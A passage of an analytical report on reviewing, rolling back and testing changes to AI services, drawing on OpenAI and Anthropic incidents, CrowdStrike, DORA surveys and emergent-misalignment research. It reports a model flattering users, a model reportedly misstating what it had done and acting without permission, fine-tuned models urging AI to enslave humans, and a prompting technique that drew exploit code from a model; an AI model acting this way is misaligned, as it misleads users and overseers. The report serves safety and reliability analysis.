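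The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks, and the automated test results looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. But some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to weigh the few testers' concerns against the good results, and it released the update.

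OpenAI's A/B test had little chance of catching the model's flattery, although an A/B test is a small staged release and should catch problems that reviewers miss. OpenAI's measures for such tests include thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had probably pushed the model toward flattery in training. Nypro's leak test at Flixborough had a similar weakness, because an unsafe pipe could pass it as easily as a safe one.

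### The Sunday patch and the rollback

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by patching the system prompt on 27 April, two days after the update had reached all users. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the prompt before and after the patch, using copies that a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, said that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" but had "found an antidote".

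In its report of 2 May, OpenAI blamed the training instead. The prompt may have contributed too, but changing it was evidently not enough, because OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday. People often have to base an emergency fix on their first guess about the cause, which is a good reason to review the fix later.

Returning hundreds of millions of people to an old model is also a large change, and OpenAI did it gradually. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced on a Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying subscribers were still waiting. About five days had passed since the first users received the update, and the rollback had taken only about one of those days.

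OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not mention the testers' doubts or the Sunday patch, so readers could have concluded that nobody had noticed anything odd before release. The May report corrected that impression three days later.

OpenAI did not review the patch in either post. It did not report how much the new wording had reduced the flattery, or whether it kept that wording after the rollback. In April it listed system prompt changes among its longer-term remedies, so it may have kept some of the patch. If so, it was using instructions written for the faulty model with an older model that behaved differently.

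### What OpenAI promised, and a later test

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. Until then it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice.

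The promise to block releases seems to have had some effect. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Under the process OpenAI described in May 2025, poor results on deception would not normally have stopped a launch. But industry leaders were also warning publicly about AI risks that month, and OpenAI might have cancelled the release even without the promise.

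### The workaround that Anthropic removed

The compiler fault had the longest history of Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025. In December 2024 Anthropic installed a temporary workaround for a problem in how its software chose words. Removing the workaround in August 2025 exposed a deeper fault.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate software then picks from the most probable ones. Sorting the whole vocabulary every time is slow, so engineers may use approximate top-k, which finds a set of likely tokens faster but can make small errors. InfoQ reports that a latent bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips made the compiler mistranslate this operation.

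Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 95% probability as the next word after "The capital of France is". If the shortcut wrongly leaves "Paris" out of the set, the software picks from the words that share the remaining 5%, and the user gets a wrong or bizarre answer. The model's weights haven't changed, so an engineer who checks only the model will find nothing wrong.

The workaround hid the compiler bug while it was in place, so Anthropic had little reason to look for one. In an early notice quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that the bad answers had occurred from 26 August to 5 September and that the problem was resolved.

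Removing a temporary fix from software is a change in its own right, just as it is at a plant. By August 2025, Anthropic had been running its service with the workaround for about eight months, and engineers had presumably changed much of the surrounding software in that time. Removing the workaround therefore created a combination of software that nobody had run before, although a removal may seem safer than other changes because it appears to return the system to a familiar state.

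Before removing a workaround, engineers should find out what else it affects, test the system without it, and remove it for a small share of users first, keeping it ready to put back. An expiry date for a software workaround should therefore trigger a review of when and how to remove it, rather than automatic deletion. If software had deleted Anthropic's workaround automatically after three months, the deletion might have exposed the same bug in March, possibly with nobody watching. An early expiry date would still help, because the people who wrote the workaround would remember why they wrote it, and fewer later changes would depend on it.

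### A stopgap for goblins

OpenAI used another temporary fix for a much less serious problem. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch. Staff thought little of it until they saw a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", an optional personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 80 times as common per response as it was elsewhere. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's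 answers as training data.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5. Employees who tried the new model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed the goblins. The company added an instruction to suppress the goblins and gave no date for removing or reviewing it.

Mentions of goblins are unlikely to hurt anyone, but a prompt patch like this can hide the problem it treats. While the instruction stays in Codex, ordinary use will not show whether OpenAI has fixed the next model's training, so staff will need to test that model without it. This patch is easier to test than most temporary fixes because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the instruction removed. Even outsiders can use it to check whether the patch is still needed.

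### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began complaining in March 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On the high setting Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort made answers slightly less intelligent but much faster for most tasks. Users soon complained about the loss of quality. Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April. Engineers had known exactly what they changed and could have changed it back at any time,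 but the company took 34 days to decide that it had been a mistake.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug caused it to keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

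This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. The IAEA asks nuclear plants to consider existing temporary changes when they review a new one, and this case is a good reason to apply the same rule to software experiments.

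The last change was a line Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic did not report how many tests it had run. If it ran enough, the score on one could fall by 3% by chance, though the matching drop in two models makes that less likely.

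Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every later change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less intelligent, and said more staff would use the same version as the public.

Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is hard to reconcile with the March change, in which it knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed. The statement is true only if "models" means the weights and not the settings people use them with. Users experience the whole deployed system, so companies should review changes to default settings as carefully as other changes that affect answer quality.

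### Emergency changes to access and filters

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Tom's Hardware reports that the dispute concerned a technique that Amazon researchers found. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. A US government body reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it. The 99% figure does not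 measure how well the filter handles variations on the technique.

This was an emergency change in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic had no time for a full review. It was also much broader than the order required, because the company had no narrower control ready. Chemical plants have to write their emergency shutdown procedures in advance. An AI company could also prepare ways to withdraw a model from some users or disable some of its abilities.

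Filters can also be off for a long time without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The flag also turned off logging, so reviewers received no record of the traffic. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

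Anthropic later used one of its models to review every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. That is fairly reassuring about what happened, but the company found out only after eleven months of exposure. An exemption like this should have an expiry date and an owner, and it should never disable the filter's log as well.

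### Whether easy rollback makes prior review less important

Software engineers can often undo a bad change in minutes or hours, whereas nobody could undo the explosion at Flixborough. The delays in the companies' accounts are a good test of whether this difference justifies releasing AI changes with little review and reversing the ones that go wrong. The table measures delays from the day each change first affected users. "At most" marks delays measured to the day the fault ended, because the company must have noticed the fault, or made a first fix, by then.

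| Change | Time to detect | Time to first fix | Time to restore fully | Review published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | About 3 days (prompt patch) | About 5 days | May 2025, but not of the patch |
| Wrong server setting at Anthropic | At most 8 days | At most 8 days | 8 days | September 2025 |
| Removal of Anthropic's workaround | At most 10 days | At most 10 days | 10 days to almost two weeks | September 2025 |
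| Claude Code: lower default effort | Complaints began soon after release | Clearer settings, no date given | 34 days | April 2026 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days | 15 days | April 2026 |
| Claude Code: word limits | At most 4 days | 4 days | 4 days | April 2026 |
| Goblins | Within weeks of GPT-5.1's launch | About 4 months | Not by late April 2026 | April 2026 |
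| Biology filters off for contractors | About 11 months | About 11 months | About 11 months | August 2026 |
| Fable 5 suspension | Does not apply | Same day | 19 days | June 2026 |

A bad change affects people for as long as it takes to notice it, find the cause, decide what to do and undo the change. Easy rollback shortens only the last step. If OpenAI had rolled back GPT-4o in 12 hours instead of 24, it would have cut the five days by about a tenth. Instant rollback would have made almost no difference in the cases of the default effort setting and the biology filters, because the company could already reverse both changes quickly once it decided to.

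Prior review missed faults at both companies, but their accounts also describe checks that could have caught them before release. The flattering model passed OpenAI's tests, and Anthropic's reviewers missed the reasoning bug. These failures are a better argument for relying on rollback and putting the effort into monitoring instead of review. However, Anthropic found the harm from its word limits as soon as it ran a broader set of tests. Opus 4.7 also found the reasoning bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic already knew there was a bug and did not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound code.

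The cases in the table also make prior review look less effective than it is, because almost all of them are changes that passed review and then failed. Changes that reviewers stopped would rarely become reported incidents. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, because OpenAI had already planned its release.

Easy rollback can justify lighter review when a failure would be noticed quickly and do little lasting harm. Claude Code's word limits nearly met these conditions, and Anthropic removed them within four days. But easy rollback is a poor reason to relax review of changes to filters, logs or permissions. Users who learn something dangerous while a filter is off still know it after the filter is restored. And if a change disables the monitoring that would have revealed a fault, the company may not know it has anything to roll back.

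### Which incidents companies publish

Companies decide which of these incidents the public can read about. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about GPT-4o, since MacRumors reports that people were mocking its answers online within days. Anthropic's accounts of Claude's declining quality also followed weeks of complaints. But outsiders had almost no way of discovering the contractors' missing filters, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report in August 2026, about four months after the filters started running on the contractors' traffic.

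This selection could make detection times look shorter or longer than they really are. Faults that users can't see probably last longer, because users can't help companies find them, and many may never appear in a public report. But companies also have little reason to write at length about a bad prompt that an engineer spotted and reversed within ten minutes. An average of the times in the table would therefore mean very little. A company could provide a more useful figure by logging every emergency change and rollback, including routine ones, and publishing the totals.

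## Studies of urgent fixes and change approval in software

Researchers have examined thousands of bug fixes, and at Microsoft they had access to hundreds of thousands of incidents in AI services. These samples are far larger than those in the AI companies' own reports. Survey researchers have also challenged the assumption behind many approval procedures that a change is safer when someone outside the team approves it.

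### How often fixes are faulty

The best-known study of faulty fixes is *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011). Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years. About 15 to 24% of the fixes were incorrect, according to *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), a study of the Linux kernel. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a programmer's summary of the research, explains that a fix can leave the bug in place, remove only part of it, or break something else.

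Most other estimates are lower, partly because they count different things. The software researcher Capers Jones estimated that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, but more than 20% do in some very complex, badly structured programs. Jones did not count repairs that merely failed to work. *Security Fix Dynamics* summarizes a study by Li and Paxson of more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that 7% of the fixes were incomplete and 5% caused new problems, although the median fix changed only seven lines. *SoK* (2026), a study of 6,946 Linux kernel bugs, found that 4.1% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix. This figure is a minimum, because a faulty fix counts only if somebody has found the fault and the later repair is also in the collection.

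The highest figure is for machine learning code. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that 29% of 100 fixes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, introduced new bugs. Strangers had posted these fixes online, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate at a company that reviews its code. The more useful result is that only about 7% of the new bugs were of the same type as the old ones, so a test for the original bug would often miss the new one. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed several patches, recommends checking that a security fix stops the attack, leaves normal functions working and adds no new flaws.

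Even at the lowest of these rates, a team that made 100 fixes should expect about four of them to need fixing again, so a review after the fact would have faults to find. None of the figures separates hurried fixes from unhurried ones, so they do not show that haste makes fixes worse.

There is less research on hotfixes themselves. *HotBugs.jar* (2025) searched ten projects of the Apache open-source foundation and confirmed 679 hotfixes among more than 190,000 commits (saved sets of edits), or fewer than one in 250. It does not give a failure rate for them. *Hot Fixing Software* (2024), a review of the field, cites a study in which 80% of the games examined had received urgent updates. Games that developers updated frequently were more likely to have a high share of urgent updates. Frequent releases may let more bugs through, or developers who can release quickly may be more willing to issue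 urgent updates. The review also cites a study of Google's app store which concluded that hotfixes do not harm an app as long as they only fix bugs and add no features. Plants have a similar reason to limit an emergency change to what the emergency requires.

### What staff do when an AI service fails

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected Microsoft's internal records of hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. The incidents occurred in services such as the one that gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers read a smaller set of severe incidents closely to classify their causes and remedies. Company policy kept them from publishing the size of that set, so readers cannot judge how precise the study's percentages are.

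| How the severe incidents ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc fix, such as blocking a user or limiting requests | 22.4% |
| The service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Configuration edit | 13.0% |
| Infrastructure fix, such as adding or restarting machines | 12.1% |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| New or corrected code | 7.6% |

New code is the closest of these to a hotfix. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but staff used new code half as often as rollback because it takes longer to write and release. New code may also be riskier. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) points out that developers who repair a fault during an outage have little time to test the repair.

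Chen and colleagues give no single figure for incidents caused by changes. Changes probably caused at least 15% of incidents, judging by how often engineers rolled one back. Configuration problems, code bugs and operating errors together caused 58.7%, but not all of these incidents followed a recent change, since some came from old settings that failed only when traffic surged.

Other collections also suggest that settings deserve as much attention as code. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors were the most common cause of cloud failures. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, changes that followed an incident were 4.6 times as likely as other changes to involve server configuration. A second study of AI services, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), sorted 156 severe incidents into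 four types, including faulty model configuration. Public reports are a poor substitute for internal records like these. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gathered 950 public reports from five cloud systems, but one software company, Atlassian, wrote 429 of them, and the collection has only 832 remedies.

Many of the remedies at Microsoft were probably temporary changes. Staff used ad hoc fixes to treat a symptom before they understood its cause. In 5.4% of incidents they raised a limit, such as the time allowed for a request, a change that Chen and colleagues describe as a short-term strategy. Staff used one of these two remedies in more than a quarter of the severe incidents. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the fixes had expiry dates or anyone later removed them.

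Microsoft also took about 1.7 times as long, on average, to resolve AI incidents as incidents in other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. A model that gives bad answers may produce no error message, so users are often the first to notice. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft's monitoring may have improved since the data ended in early 2024.

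### The case for small, frequent changes

Many software engineers believe that changes are safer when they are smaller and released more often. The main evidence comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that surveys software teams.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* argues that heavy approval procedures slow releases down, so teams save up changes and release them in large batches. Large batches have larger effects and are likely to fail more often. For example, if one edit in 100 is faulty, a release of 50 edits has about a 40% chance of containing at least one fault. If the release fails, engineers must work out which of the 50 edits is responsible, which they would not have to do if they released one edit at a time.

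DORA recommends that a colleague who knows the code review each change during development, with automated tests to catch bad changes early and monitoring to detect those the tests miss. Members of a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes from many teams, may be too far from the work to understand the consequences. DORA also criticizes companies that put every change through the same process regardless of risk.

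DORA says teams should make their normal change process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies. This is an attractive alternative to a separate emergency route because staff would follow steps they use every day. Few plants could do the same, since a thorough hazard study can't be finished in minutes.

### How strong the survey evidence is

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) tested these ideas in a survey of almost 1,000 people. Respondents whose organizations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who had a clear approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top-performing group.

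DORA recruited people through email lists, social media and word of mouth, so the sample probably leans toward teams that already knew its methods. The survey asked about practices and results at a single point in time, and the researchers looked for correlations between the two.

Such correlations do not establish the cause. Boards may make teams perform worse, but a company may also set up a board because its releases keep failing. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Old, tangled software could also cause both the failures and the caution. DORA found that company size made a difference, but it could not rule out every such explanation.

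DORA grouped teams by how often they released, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures and what share of their changes failed. Waiting for a board's approval makes a change take longer to reach users, so part of the 2.6-fold difference may reflect only that delay.

The finding on failed changes avoids that problem, but batch size can distort it. In the example of 50 edits, releasing them together gives a 40% chance of a failed release, while releasing them one at a time gives a failure rate of 1%, even though the code is equally good. If boards lead to larger releases, the resulting rise in the failure rate could hide a real benefit from their scrutiny.

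Vinta Software quotes a much stronger claim from *Accelerate*, the DORA researchers' 2018 book, that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". A survey of this kind cannot establish that. But in a separate survey, described in *The New Change Management*, the market research firm Forrester found that effective change management was associated with better availability, while sending every change to a board was not. This makes it less likely that DORA's result is a quirk of its sample. Together the surveys give companies little reason to expect a general-purpose board to prevent failures, though they are much weaker evidence about whether a specialist should examine a single dangerous change.

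### Later results on AI-written code

DORA's later surveys examined AI coding tools. According to Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), DORA estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

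Google Cloud (2025) explains that AI increases the number of changes, which causes instability where teams lack strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. These are correlations too, but they suggest that frequent change is safe only if testing keeps up. Even peer review, which DORA recommends in place of approval boards, may not keep up. In his talk *AI is an Amplifier*, DORA's Nathen Harvey (2026) treats code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to move beyond.

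*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports newer, more encouraging figures from more than 22 million automated build and test runs in August 2026. The success rate for teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low. The newsletter belongs to CircleCI, which sells such testing, and a successful run does not guarantee that users will have no trouble. *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) describes how Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to cope with the increase.

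### CrowdStrike's fast route

In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which watches customers' machines for attacks, crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating Falcon. New versions of the program go through automated and manual tests before going to CrowdStrike's own staff and early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, took a faster route because attackers' methods change quickly, and one of these files caused the crash. They went through an automatic check but had no staged release, and customers could not delay them.

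At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released one of these files to Windows machines to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The route existed for urgent changes, but this one does not seem to have been an emergency, since CrowdStrike described it as part of regular operations.

The underlying mistake was in the program, which had passed the full set of tests before its release in February. One part of the program expected 21 pieces of data, but another supplied only 20. The tests and the first four rule sets of this kind allowed any value in the 21st place, so the program never had to read it. A rule in the July file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

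CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists several checks that could have prevented the crashes. The program did not confirm that a 21st value existed before reading it, and the automatic checker was written on the false assumption that the value would be there. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new kind of rule once, in March, but did not repeat the test for each later rule set. A staged release could have confined the crashes to a small group of machines, though the fault would have remained.

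CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. Each affected machine had saved the file to disk, and Falcon starts very early in the boot process to catch malicious software, so a machine could read the bad file and crash again before downloading the correction. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% as many of its Windows installations were online as before the update.

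Supporters of small, frequent changes can fairly reply that CrowdStrike followed only part of their advice, since it lacked thorough tests and gradual release. An approval board would probably not have helped, because its members would have seen two new rule sets of a kind that had already worked four times. But the case is strong evidence against trusting a change because it is small or because the company can withdraw it quickly. Other software changes are hard to reverse for different reasons. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* notes that a change to a database's structure or data may need repair by hand.

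### Why plants and software teams have different rules

Evidence from both software and plants shows that a repair can create a new fault, as the cooling water did at Flixborough, and that reviewers need to understand the changes they review. The ink factory, where executives approved the faulty dust collector, is consistent with DORA's doubts about distant approval boards. Both fields also have reason to sort changes by risk. Plants exempt replacements in kind and sometimes use a short form for minor changes, much as DORA favors a lighter process for low-risk software changes.

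Chemical plant rules and DORA's software guidance differ on how much must happen before a change takes effect. An American chemical plant must assess even an urgent change before making it, and often needs an independent approver. DORA would let a teammate approve most software changes and rely on tests and monitoring to catch the bad ones.

The severity of failures explains much of this difference. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, that outside review stops a third of the faulty ones, and that each review costs $2,000 in delay and staff time. Preventing one failure then takes about 30 reviews and costs $60,000. That is too much for an online shop that would lose $5,000 from a failed update, but well worth spending at a plant where a failure could kill 28 people.

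But cost cannot explain all of it, because outside review that stopped no faulty changes would waste money at a chemical plant too. The main question is how many faulty changes a review catches, and neither field has measured this well. DORA also asked about approval rather than hazard review, so its result casts more doubt on extra signatures than on hazard studies.

Bad software changes are not always easy to catch and undo. CrowdStrike's file contained only configuration data, but it went to millions of machines and could stop them from receiving the fix. In Microsoft's AI services, the weak point was monitoring, which a light approval process depends on to catch bad changes.

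## Experiments and calculations on testing a change before release

How many faulty changes a review catches depends partly on how much time the reviewers have, and in an emergency they may have only a few hours. Experiments show that small changes to an AI model can have effects far from the subject of the change, where nobody may think to look. A few hours may therefore not be enough, even though a person can read a one-line edit to a system prompt in seconds and a computer can put thousands of questions to the edited model in an hour.

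### Narrow retraining with broad effects

The best-known experiment used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code that contained a security hole, with no comment or warning. As the researchers expected, the model started writing insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

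The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and had another model grade the answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers had selected the questions, these rates don't predict how often the models would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

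Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code with the user openly asking for it, for example for teaching. They suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself. A reviewer who checked only the code could not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one.

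Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in 12 combinations of model and training set, using 822 questions. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that the original model had represented internally as similar to the training examples. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misbehaviour by about half. A reviewer could therefore get a reassuring result by choosing questions unlike the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions.

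Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some have found internal features, including one they describe as a "toxic persona", that grow stronger in training and cause the bad answers. Li and colleagues doubt that a single feature explains every case. They identified the supposed misalignment feature in a model trained on insecure code, but removing that feature from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the same components are responsible in different models.

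It is also unclear how easily more training can repair the damage. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to fix the problem, and further bad training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the quick fix largely disappeared and the problem could return. A company that has kept the old weights should restore them rather than try to remove a fault with more training.

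### One-line edits to a prompt

These results apply to retraining. According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, emergent misalignment did not appear when the model only saw the examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues found that telling a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern of bad answers than fine-tuning did. Betley's experiment does not show that a careless line in a system prompt will make a chatbot praise dictators.

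A prompt can expose a fault that training introduced. When Betley and colleagues added "Answer with a JSON" (a data format used by programmers) to the system prompt of their fine-tuned GPT-4o, it gave more harmful answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite effect in Claude, where Anthropic's published system prompts made several trained-in faults much rarer but did not eliminate them. Any prompt hotfix for a training problem has the same limit, including the patches OpenAI used against flattery and talk of goblins.

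Prompt edits also have side effects, and requests for short answers are the best-studied example. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly" on questions that contained misinformation. Asking for brevity made 11 of 17 models significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, by up to 20%. Explaining that a question rests on a false claim probably takes more than a few words.

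But *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) found that the instruction "Please write as concisely as possible" lowered correctness by only 1.7 percentage points on a more general set of questions. Both results can be right. A company that ran only the general test would have seen a small, acceptable drop in correctness and missed the larger drop. The effect also varies by model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%, so a test on a cheap small model could badly understate an edit's effect on a large one.

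Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much a short system prompt changed the internal computation of 17 models. Lines that gave the model a character, such as a Shakespearean actor, noticeably altered about half of its layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. Formatting lines altered 45% of layers, and safety lines altered only 7%, hardly more than an almost empty prompt. Safety lines may still work, because a small internal change may be enough. Usama and Chang cite work in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled refusals. Still, the results suggest that a harmless-looking line about tone or layout needs at least as much testing as one about safety.

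A change can break many answers while barely moving the average score. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had one model revise another's prompts and tracked every answer. On a test of 49 legal questions, one revision corrected eight answers and broke nine, so the score fell by one question although 17 results changed. Some of those changes may be noise, since a hosted model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Reviewers should still compare the old and new versions question by question, because the eight corrections don't help users who depended on the nine broken answers.

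Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found that adding general rules to the user's message, rather than the system prompt, raised a small model's score for extracting data from 4 to 22 out of 30 but lowered its score for answering from supplied documents with citations from 26 to 9. A second model got slightly better at both tasks. The models and tests were small, but the first model's drop is too large to be due to chance.

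Testing a new line of a prompt by itself may not be enough. Anthropic wrote that the word limits it added to Claude Code in April 2026 caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Tests should use the complete prompt and the model that will receive it.

### How many tests a rare fault needs

If a fault appears in a share p of replies, the chance that a single test misses it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

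n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault that appears once in 1,000 replies, n is 2,995. A good shortcut is to divide three by p.

| Fault appears once in | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Appearances per day at ten million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 replies | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 replies | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 replies | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 replies | 2,995,731 | 10 |

A company that could produce and grade ten replies a second would need five minutes for the 2,995 tests, about 50 minutes for the 29,956, and three and a half days for the number in the last row. In a six-hour emergency, it could reliably find faults as rare as about one in 72,000 replies, so running the tests is not the main obstacle.

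Grading is harder, because automatic graders make mistakes. If one reply in 1,000 is faulty and the grader wrongly flags 1% of sound replies, 2,995 tests will produce about 30 false alarms and three real faults, and somebody has to tell them apart. Detecting that an existing fault has become more common is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would need roughly 23,500 replies from each version.

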